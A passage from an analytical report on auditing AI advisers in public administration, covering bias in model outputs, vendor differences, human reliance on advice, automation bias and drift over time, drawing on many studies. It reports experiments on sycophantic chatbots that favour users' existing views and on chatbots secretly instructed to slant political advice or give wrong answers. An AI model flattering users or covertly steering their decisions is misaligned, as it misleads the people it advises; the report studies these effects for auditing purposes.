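The difference between the two gaps, about −0.30, is called an interaction. It shows that the effect of the source depended on the argument. If the model simply preferred one group, the gap would be the same for both texts. An audit that used only the civil-rights text would have found almost nothing. GPT-4o and Jev showed no interaction above 0.05 on any pair tested.

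The follow-up had no version without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the College Republicans' name raised it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) included such a version. Four models' ratings largely agreed when the prompt didn't say who had written a statement, but naming an author shifted them. In an example Loi cites from this paper, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

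Loi argues that who makes a claim is evidence when nobody can check the claim directly, so ignoring sources isn't a neutral default either. The licensing agency would reasonably trust a former employer's reference more than the same words from the applicant's cousin. The agency has to decide which sources should matter, and by how much, before it runs a paired audit.

### Clues in the way people write

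Applicants' letters contain clues about the applicants that the form doesn't record. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models respond to such clues. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots and added a standard question to the end of each. One set of questions gave all the relevant facts about a person and asked whether that person qualified for a US government benefit. The right answer never depended on who had written the conversation.

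The researchers called a model "sensitive" to gender on a question if its answers differed significantly between men and another group, and "biased" if its answers differed in the same direction across a whole set of questions, which is closer to a lean. Llama 3 and Qwen3, two openly available models, were sensitive to some identities on more than half the questions in some areas. Both were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for benefits. The consistent differences in salary advice were small, with the largest just over $400.

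The sensitivity figures probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. For the medical and legal sets, Kearney and colleagues chose the questions on which each model was most uncertain, where answers are easiest to change. The conversations also differed in both content and style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. But the experiment shows that changing only the name or nationality on a form, as some audits do, can miss part of what a model responds to.

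It gives another reason to be cautious about using a second model as the reference. The two models' biases tended to point in the same direction in medical advice and political facts, and in opposite directions in legal information. Agreement between models could therefore hide a shared lean, and when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which of them is leaning.

### One test set for every version and vendor

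The agency needs a fixed test set to detect a change in lean over time. It could store 2,000 files with the exact questions that caseworkers ask about them, and rerun the set at every model update or change of vendor. Since the files stay the same, a change in the recommendations can't come from a change in the applicants.

Suppose that after the first update, 25 files switch from "grant" to "refuse" and 15 switch the other way. Refusals rise by a net ten, or half a percentage point. The standard error of the net change is about √(25 + 15), or 6.3 files, so the rise could easily be chance. After four such updates, a comparison with the original version might show 70 files switching to "refuse" and 30 to "grant". The net increase is now 40, which is four times its standard error of √100, or 10. An agency that compared each version only with the previous one could approve all four updates and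 miss a two-point change. The agency should keep the first version's answers, because the vendor may later withdraw that version.

The agency should run the test through the same screen, document search and instructions that staff use. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that filters, default instructions and stored information about the user can change an answer, so two products built on the same model may behave differently. The agency should withhold the test files from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the adviser to them. As the law changes, the agency will need to add new files and keep the old ones for comparison.

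Testing only at announced updates isn't enough. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly sends language models the same queries on 421 social topics and records refusals to answer. Metaxa and Engler, who work on the project, report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion appeared to rise while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, then fell again a week later. They don't claim to know why. An audit in any other week would have missed the change. AI Watchman tracks refusals rather than lean, but an agency could run its licensing files on the same weekly schedule. Metaxa and Engler want researchers to build permanent monitoring of this kind across companies, countries and languages, because nobody can go back and ask last year's chatbot a new question, though they acknowledge that it would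 be expensive.

Changing vendors can alter the advice more than an update does. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same checklist for analysing policy documents. ChatGPT and Claude found cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements in a US rule on AI exports, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export-control document. Across the full set, Grok put more than 80% of its weight on a single policy dimension in over a third of its analyses. Carvão and colleagues can't tell whether training, default instructions or something else caused the differences. They advise agencies to record the model, version and prompts they use.

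The finding that some models oversimplify policies is less certain than the finding that the models differ. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), the underlying study, explains that the reference was a scoring system that measures how similar a document's text is to descriptions of each policy dimension. It gave the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Texts about public policy share a lot of vocabulary, so similarity scores will tend to indicate several goals in almost any of them.

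### Advice that leans toward the user

An adviser can also lean toward whatever its user already thinks. If it encourages strict caseworkers to refuse and lenient ones to grant, its average lean may be zero. A paired audit can detect this by submitting the same file twice, once from a caseworker inclined to refuse and once from one inclined to grant.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested both the advice and the decisions that followed. Each of 1,510 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, which ranged from forecasting share prices to dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk to one instructed to be more flattering.

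The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. But participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, about a fifth of the gap between them. Their errors also shrank on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chats outweighed the flattery.

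The more flattering chatbot still favoured the participant's side more strongly, by 59 points compared with 29 for the ordinary chatbot, and it brought people no closer together than deciding alone did. It was far more flattering than the 54 other models tested, while the ordinary chatbot was about average.

This is good evidence that ordinary flattery does not drive individual users to extremes, but it has little bearing on drift. The experiment measured the gap between people who leaned up and people who leaned down, which would not change if a chatbot moved both groups up by the same amount. But such a shift would raise an agency's refusal rate. Three-minute chats about unfamiliar tasks also differ greatly from managers asking for years whether their own practice is sound.

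### Objections to testing advice

Many audits use questions that the auditor made up, but real users may ask something quite different. AlgorithmWatch had trouble obtaining officials' actual prompts. A freedom of information request by *New Scientist* had produced seven from a British minister, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry replied that its minister had not used chatbots in his official role, although he had told a newspaper that he often used them for one or two hours a day. An agency that audits its own adviser can sample files and questions from its own logs. It can also mix the test files with ordinary work, in case a model responds differently to prompts that look like tests.

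Some useful comparisons don't need a neutral reference. A fixed test set can show that this year's version recommends more refusals than last year's, whichever version is right. Other comparisons do need a reference, and they face a more basic objection that no neutral one exists, so any lean they measure reflects the auditor's own views. Metaxa and Engler accept that choices such as neutrality versus accuracy have no "objective" answer. For these comparisons, the agency can report the lean against both the written rules and a staff panel.

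People are not a neutral reference either. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labelling news comments as the work of a person, an AI or both biased American participants' judgments of them more than it biased language models' judgments. An adviser with a measurable lean could still be more even-handed than the staff it advises.

The third objection is that a lean in the advice need not reach the decisions, since caseworkers may ignore it or correct for it. This is true, as Conlon and Schwardmann's results show. An audit of the advice can't replace a measurement of decisions, but it can show where to look and how large an effect to expect. For example, if people with old fines make up a fifth of applicants, the adviser that adds ten points to their refusals would raise the agency's overall refusal rate by two points if caseworkers followed every one of those recommendations. If they followed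 half, the rate would rise by one point. A larger rise would have to come from something else, possibly including the adviser's summaries and draft letters.

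## How far people follow the advice

A lean in the advice changes an agency's decisions only if caseworkers rely on the advice. Reliance is how far receiving the advice moves a person's decision toward it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A caseworker who distrusts the adviser may still follow its advice to save time.

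To measure reliance, researchers ask people for a judgment, show them advice and then ask again. When the judgment is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

W = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a caseworker at the licensing agency puts an applicant's risk of misconduct at 30 out of 100, sees the adviser's figure of 70 and settles on 50. W is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.5, because the caseworker moved halfway to the adviser's figure. W is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. It is undefined when the first judgment equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close.

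The average weight people give to advice can obscure its effect on their decisions. Suppose two caseworkers both give an adviser's ratings an average weight of 0.5. Each initially rates ten applicants at 30, the adviser rates all ten at 70, and the agency refuses anyone rated 60 or above. One caseworker moves to 50 every time and refuses nobody. The other ignores the advice on five files, adopts it on the other five, and refuses five people.

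### Why a high agreement rate proves little

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can use the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the advice. Teams with the same agreement rate can have very different switch fractions, as in this invented example of two teams with 1,000 files each.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| First decision already matched the advice | 900 | 600 |
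| First decision differed from the advice | 100 | 400 |
| Caseworker then switched to the advice | 30 | 330 |
| Final agreement rate | 93% | 93% |
| Switch fraction | 30% | 82.5% |

Two teams of caseworkers can agree with an AI adviser about equally often even if one would have reached nearly the same decisions alone and the adviser changed a third of the other's decisions. An agency that stores only the advice and the final decision can't tell these teams apart. A high agreement rate may just mean that the caseworkers and the adviser are both right most of the time.

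Recording a first judgment takes time and may change behaviour, since people who have committed to a view may defend it. The method also fails for summaries that caseworkers read before forming a view, so the agency then has to compare caseworkers who see the summary with others who don't.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to act when there is none, despite available evidence that the automation is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The 50-point difference is a better measure of the automation's influence than the 75%, because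 some pilots would have made the mistake anyway.

Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A caseworker at the licensing agency makes the first error by following advice to refuse an applicant over an old fine, although the rules on the screen say to disregard the fine. The caseworker makes the second by missing the impossible dates on a forged reference that the adviser did not flag. The first error adds a refusal and the second adds a grant, so they can offset each other, and an agency could have a lot of automation bias and an unchanged refusal rate.

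The definition requires that contrary evidence was available. If nothing in the file contradicted the advice and the adviser is usually right, following it may be justified trust, even if the advice later proves wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the system anyway. Making the evidence more prominent might help the first group but probably not the second. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which is sensible for assigning blame, but an agency measuring drift should count those errors because they also change decisions.

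People can also rely on advice too little, which is called algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which people who had seen an algorithm err avoided or discounted its advice, even when it outperformed human judgment. An agency therefore has to measure separately how often staff follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice, because caseworkers who follow 80% of all recommendations may be rejecting good ones or rejecting at random.

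Selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, can bias decisions even if the advice itself is unbiased. Suppose the AI's advice differs from caseworkers' first decisions on 100 files from foreign applicants, recommending refusal on 50 and a grant on the other 50. If caseworkers accept 30 of the recommendations to refuse and 10 of the recommendations to grant, the agency refuses 20 more people than it would have without the advice, and an audit of the advice alone would not detect the problem.

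### Three experiments in the Netherlands

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested automation bias and selective adherence on members of the Dutch public and on civil servants. Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

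The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. In the second and third experiments, the low-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. The table shows the share of participants who dismissed that teacher.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
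|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The surname comparisons include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

None of the experiments found automation bias. Members of the public followed algorithms and human experts at about the same rate, and civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than human experts. The abstract's description of the third experiment as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias" is easy to misread, because those findings were negative.

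Selective adherence appeared only in the second experiment, and the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the surnames was significant in the one-sided test that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had planned (p = 0.042), but not in the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). The difference was no larger for the algorithm's advice than for the human experts' advice. Among civil servants, it was significant in the opposite direction.

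The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the human experts was small enough to be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants wary of both algorithms and discrimination, though they accept that some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. They also warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems.

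These results provide only limited evidence about drift. Every participant saw a score, so the experiments can compare algorithms with human experts but can't show how far either moved decisions. Even the low rates in the table may overstate reliance. In the first experiment, 11.2% of the algorithm group dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, so some of those who seemed to follow the score may have chosen carelessly or for reasons of their own. The first two experiments combined could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more, ten times the licensing agency's annual rise in refusals.

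Some evidence of selective adherence comes from outside the laboratory. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky courts, where judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one.

### When several answers are defensible

The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score. A caseworker with a borderline file often has no such evidence against the advice, because either a grant or a refusal would be reasonable. Following the advice on such a file isn't an error, so tests for automation bias don't cover it, even though a slow push toward refusal could have most of its effect on these files.

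In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an ordinary version of GPT-3.5 or to one with hidden instructions that made it liberal or conservative.

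Both slanted chatbots moved budgets in their own direction, even among people of the opposite party. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave most of it to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal one took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education. The conversations averaged about five exchanges.

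The chatbots' political slant worked mainly through emphasis. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three chatbots used, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A case summary that overemphasizes some considerations could influence a caseworker in the same way.

The experiment shows that a strong, deliberate slant can move people who are spending imaginary money. It doesn't show how far a mild slant would move an official, and it used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The control chatbot may not have been neutral. In a separate task about little-known policies, it unexpectedly moved members of both parties toward the liberal side on the topics that liberals usually support.

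*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested how an AI's presentation of a recommendation affects people when the recommendation itself stays the same. The 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical shares, chosen so that any order was defensible, and then discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance. When the AI framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Matching its tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect. An AI adviser that stores information about individual caseworkers could therefore become more influential without changing its recommendations.

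### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The paper tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five cents.

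In the first experiment, one group worked on puzzles alone and another could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, advice correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, advice wrong | 31.5% |

When participants opened the chat and received wrong advice, they gave the chatbot's answer 79.8% of the time. This widely reported figure overstates reliance because it measures agreement, and many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. The fall in accuracy is a better guide, and it is still large. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice. If an unopened chat had no effect, the overall fall of 14.3 points implies a fall of about 27 points when they did open it (14.3 / 0.528).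 If those participants would otherwise have done as well as the group without a chatbot, the wrong advice eliminated nearly 60% of their correct answers.

Time pressure did not increase reliance on wrong advice in the second experiment. Participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit. However, the time limit did reduce the number of people who rejected the wrong advice and then found the right answer.

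Payment and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. The licensing agency would struggle to copy this, because it never learns how a refused applicant would have behaved with a licence. It could give caseworkers feedback on files where the rules determine the answer, but not on many borderline ones.

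Shaw told the science news site PsyPost that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of ordinary AI use, as Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. The theory behind the experiments treats AI as a third system of human thought, beside intuition and deliberation. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) accept that this theory captures something important but argue for a rival account. The measured changes in accuracy don't depend on which theory is right.

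Advice can also make people less willing to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened even when participants had an incentive to be accurate. The AI was wrong on almost every question by design, so the effect may differ with a reliable adviser. At the licensing agency, the equivalent of "I don't know" is a letter asking the applicant about the blank answer on the form. If confident advice discourages such letters, some applicants who could have explained the blank will be refused.

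### Do people notice the influence?

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 54% of the participants who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Their decisions moved about as much as those of participants who missed it. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest protective effect from noticing the slant, and the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the results don't support the idea that warning people about bias is enough.

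In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants who heard the personalised arguments reported feeling more influenced than other participants did, but they rated the AI no more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. An agency that surveys staff about the quality of its AI adviser could therefore get the same scores before and after an update that greatly increased the adviser's influence.

Confidence is also a poor warning sign. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot reported 77% confidence on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw told PsyPost that users often surrender "without realizing", but this is Shaw's belief about the mechanism. The experiments measured confidence and did not ask people whether the chatbot had influenced them.

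These findings are another reason not to rely on the British asylum staff's impression that AI summaries had not influenced their decisions.

### Judges and risk scores

Evidence from courts suggests much weaker effects. Judges in many American courts receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores and concluded that they have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial detention and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores. In one laboratory study in the review, ordinary participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

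In the one randomised field trial the review found, judges agreed with the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who received no score. The 70% again measures only agreement, and the judges might have made many of those decisions without the score.

Whether an effect is modest depends on the purpose. The review cites a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration, and calls this a small reduction. The same reduction in the licensing agency's odds of refusal would lower its refusal rate from 20% to 13.6%, or by nearly 1,300 refusals a year. The reviewers who pooled the studies rated the evidence as weak because more than half had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may be much smaller. But an effect that disappoints supporters of risk scores could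 still be several times the two-point drift that the agency is trying to detect.

Even when staff often override the advice, it may still influence their remaining decisions. Overrides can also introduce bias. In a sentencing study from Virginia, judges departed from the algorithm's advice in ways associated with longer sentences for black defendants. In a study of 62 judges, however, some outperformed the algorithm by overriding it, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. An agency therefore needs to know which recommendations its staff reject, as well as how many.

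### Are scores for judges comparable with drafts for officials?

A judge who receives a risk score can usually check it against other information. The score summarizes a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, and the judge can also read the case file and see the defendant. But an official who reads an AI summary may get most of the facts from the AI. If the summary leaves out a former employer's reference, the official has less reason to doubt the AI's recommendation.

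Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which judges who set bail claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. So a weak response to risk scores may not mean that judges resist advice in general. A caseworker at the licensing agency receives no prosecutor's recommendation, and the AI system may be the only source of advice on a case.

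The review leaves out tools that draft documents or retrieve legal information, and most of the scores it covers come from simple statistical formulas that predate modern AI. Applying its conclusion to language models would require further evidence.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas. Some heard answers from what they believed was an AI but was actually an experimenter playing recordings. The answers went against common moral views, and people reportedly conformed more when the voice added a sentence or two of reasoning, to a degree comparable with the influence of six people who all gave the same answer. This suggests that people are more likely to follow an answer when it comes with fluent reasons. But the paper describes its measure of conformity inconsistently. It calculates how far participants' answers were from those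 of a control group and treats closeness as conformity, although the AI's answers were meant to oppose that group's. Until this is cleared up, the result is weak evidence.

Summaries may have less influence than scores with a recommendation attached. Research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis. A summary without a recommendation leaves more of the decision to the reader.

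The court evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that professionals follow every number they see, but it is a poor basis for predicting what happens when software selects the facts and writes the reasons. An agency could test the difference by randomly assigning 400 archived files to caseworkers. Half the files would include a score with a mild lean toward refusal, and the other half a written summary with the same lean. A third set of files with no advice would show how far each form of advice moved decisions. No applicant would be affected, because the agency has already decided the cases.

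### From the laboratory to the institution

The case for expecting institutional drift from these experiments has five premises:

1. The adviser leans in a consistent direction.
2. People in experiments move toward the advice they receive.
3. Caseworkers respond in a similar way at work.
4. Their individual shifts add up, and supervisors or appeals don't reverse them.
5. The resulting gap between aided and unaided decisions widens over time.

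An agency can check the first premise by testing its own adviser. The second premise is well supported, at least for puzzles and for choices between defensible options.

The third is much less certain. In the earlier example, an adviser that leans against people with old fines adds 400 refusals a year if caseworkers follow all of its extra recommendations. If they followed about 60% of them, as Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have done when they consulted the chatbot, it would add about 240. If they followed them as rarely as the Dutch civil servants followed the algorithm, it would add about 20. The agency can't tell from published experiments where in this range its own staff fall.

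Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the institution. Appeals could reverse some wrongful refusals, but an appeal body that checks only whether each decision is defensible will let most borderline ones stand. Caseworkers who know the adviser is harsh may also correct for it.

The fifth premise is the weakest because nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether influence grows. If the adviser's lean and caseworkers' reliance on it don't change, the gap appears once and then stays the same size. The review of risk scores cites evidence that the scores' effect on judges declined over time. Drift requires caseworkers to change as they use the adviser, by checking less, trusting more or gradually adopting its standards, unless software updates or a change in the mix of applicants widen the gap.

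## How influence grows with repeated use

An AI adviser can stay exactly the same for four years while its effect on decisions grows, because the people who use it change. For an adviser that leans toward refusal, the effect in year t is

D(t) = e × ℓ × g(t)

Here ℓ is the share of all files on which the adviser recommends refusing someone the caseworker would otherwise have licensed. Caseworkers see the advice on a share e of those files, and g(t) is how often they then follow it. The formula assumes that the adviser never recommends licensing someone the caseworker would have refused. At the licensing agency, ℓ is 5% and e is 80%, so 1,000 of the 20,000 applications a year are such files, and caseworkers see the advice on 800 of them.

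| Year | Caseworkers give way on | Extra refusals | Added to the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% of the 800 files | 100 | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 25% | 200 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 300 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 400 | 2.0 |

Each caseworker sees about 20 of these files a year, and defers to the adviser on two or three of them in year one and ten in year four. This adviser could add at most four points, if caseworkers deferred every time.

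Wider use of the adviser could produce the same figures. If caseworkers gave way half the time from the start, but the share of files on which they looked at the advice began at 20% and grew by 20 percentage points a year, the extra refusals would again rise from 100 to 400. An agency that doesn't log how often staff open the advice could mistake wider use for growing trust.

Reliance can also fall. Wang and Baiocchi model three patterns of change: growing automation bias, gradual learning about when the advice is good, and alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore a system that warns them too often. Few experiments can show which pattern is typical. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over repeated exposure.

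### Growing trust

Most of the adviser's recommendations concern easy files, and it gets these right. A caseworker who checks a few hundred of them and finds no errors has good reason to check less, but may then also trust the adviser on the 5% of files where its recommendations are biased.

Some of the best evidence for this kind of change comes from studies of corporate credit ratings. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues report six studies, each with three sessions, in which people worked with an AI that rated companies more accurately than they did. As users gained experience, their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's. Extra information about a company generally moved people away from the AI's rating, unless that information suggested a similar rating.

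Because the AI was the better judge, its users may have learned from it. But the finding shows a weakness in the weight of advice, which measures only how far people move after their first judgment. The caseworker in the earlier example moved from 30 to 50 after seeing the adviser's 70. Suppose that in year four the same caseworker rates a similar applicant at 50, sees 70 again and settles on 60. The weight of advice is still 0.5, but the final rating is ten points higher, and an agency that refuses anyone rated 60 or above would now refuse the applicant.

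Other experiments suggest that trust starts high and has little room to grow. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 reasoning questions and then had them discuss five with a chatbot, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The chatbot had a record of arguing for right answers with some participants and wrong answers with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the chatbot's record made no difference in this case.

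People in these experiments relied heavily on the AI from the first conversations, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. Caseworkers at the licensing agency rarely learn that a refusal was wrong, so the same pattern there would shift decisions once, when the system was adopted, and the shift would then stay constant, which isn't drift. But the experiments covered only five conversations, so they are a poor guide to how caseworkers behave after a thousand files.

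*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week study from 2026, found a similar pattern in personal advice, a very different setting from licensing. Its 1,364 participants either discussed their relationships and habits with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI or used no AI. Users of the flattering AI scored 0.37 points higher than users of the neutral one on a seven-point scale of inclination to seek advice from AI relative to friends and family. The shift appeared early and persisted.

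*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations in which users followed a suggestion the chatbot had volunteered quadrupled over the period of the dataset. However, steering by the chatbot became more prominent especially after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, so the increase can't show whether an unchanged adviser's influence would grow with repeated use.

In *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, Rønning (2026) registered a more direct test of whether good advice makes managers accept bad advice later. Participants with at least a year of leadership experience worked through three business cases. A randomly chosen group received sound AI advice on the first two, about the value of a warehouse and the likely quality of a job candidate, while the other group decided them without advice. Both groups then received the same misleading advice on the last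 case. It recommended spending another $10 million to launch a product that had already cost $90 million, although the launch was forecast to lose money. The bad advice had much the same layout as the good advice and warned of one bias (loss aversion) while encouraging another.

The trial ended with 102 eligible leaders instead of the planned 200, and its registry entry listed no results when Rønning last updated it on 6 November 2026. If about half of all participants end up choosing the misleading option, groups of 53 and 49 people would have an 80% chance of revealing a difference only if it were at least roughly 27 percentage points. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against growing trust. A positive result would be ambiguous, as Rønning acknowledges, because the group that received good advice also had more practice at revising its answers.

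The licensing agency could confirm growing trust if the same caseworkers deferred to the adviser more often each year on files with the same lean, while their decisions on similar files without advice stayed the same. It could also check new recruits. If trust comes from experience with the adviser, someone who joins in year four should at first defer about as rarely as the others did in year one, unless they have already picked up the office's habits.

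### Evidence that reliance falls

By contrast, in a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, repeated six times over ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI systems and to disclose information to them, particularly in personal matters, according to a summary carried by the podcast network WRKdefined. Their willingness to delegate professional writing, which is closer to a caseworker's job, stayed about the same. The summary presents this as calibration, meaning that people learn what the tools are good for.

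The survey is probably the one that the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, conducted between September 2024 and July 2025. The country, number of waves, length and sample size all match. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, documents the data and describes several analyses as still in progress. *From Creepiness to Delegation*, a conference abstract by Ehrhardt, sets out an analysis of trust and delegation, but neither document reports the decline. The evidence for the decline is therefore second-hand, and its link to this dataset is an inference.

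According to Ehrhardt's abstract, the panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434. If the people who left differed in their attitudes to AI from those who stayed, the average answers could change between waves even if no individual's attitude did. The survey also asked about willingness, but a caseworker whose employer has built the adviser into their work software has less choice about using it than someone with a chatbot at home.

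*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that participants in a laboratory market, given the choice, often let an algorithm set or recommend their prices, but did so less as they played more rounds. When the algorithm only made recommendations, both sellers chose to use it in 62% to 72% of markets, and this share declined moderately over time. Wang and Baiocchi also cite a field experiment in which a judge received algorithmic advice on some pretrial cases. The researchers found no sign that advice on earlier cases had affected later decisions, but warned that their test may have been too weak.

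Given these results, an agency can't assume that its staff's trust in a tool will grow steadily, and has to test whether it does. Drift is still possible if trust falls, because people can become more sceptical of a tool while losing the ability to work without it.

### Losing the ability to decide alone

A caseworker who has forgotten how to weigh an old fine against a good reference may follow the adviser without trusting it. Skill loss can also affect files on which the caseworker sees no advice, and it can shift decisions in either direction. Someone who has become worse at spotting forged references will grant more licences, and someone who has forgotten the exceptions to a rule may refuse more.

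The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

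That is a large drop, but nobody randomised the doctors or the patients. The season, the mix of patients or some other change at the centres could explain part of it, and three months is too short to tell whether the decline would continue. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to clinical AI.

A longer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which is a rougher measure than counting those with confirmed adenomas.

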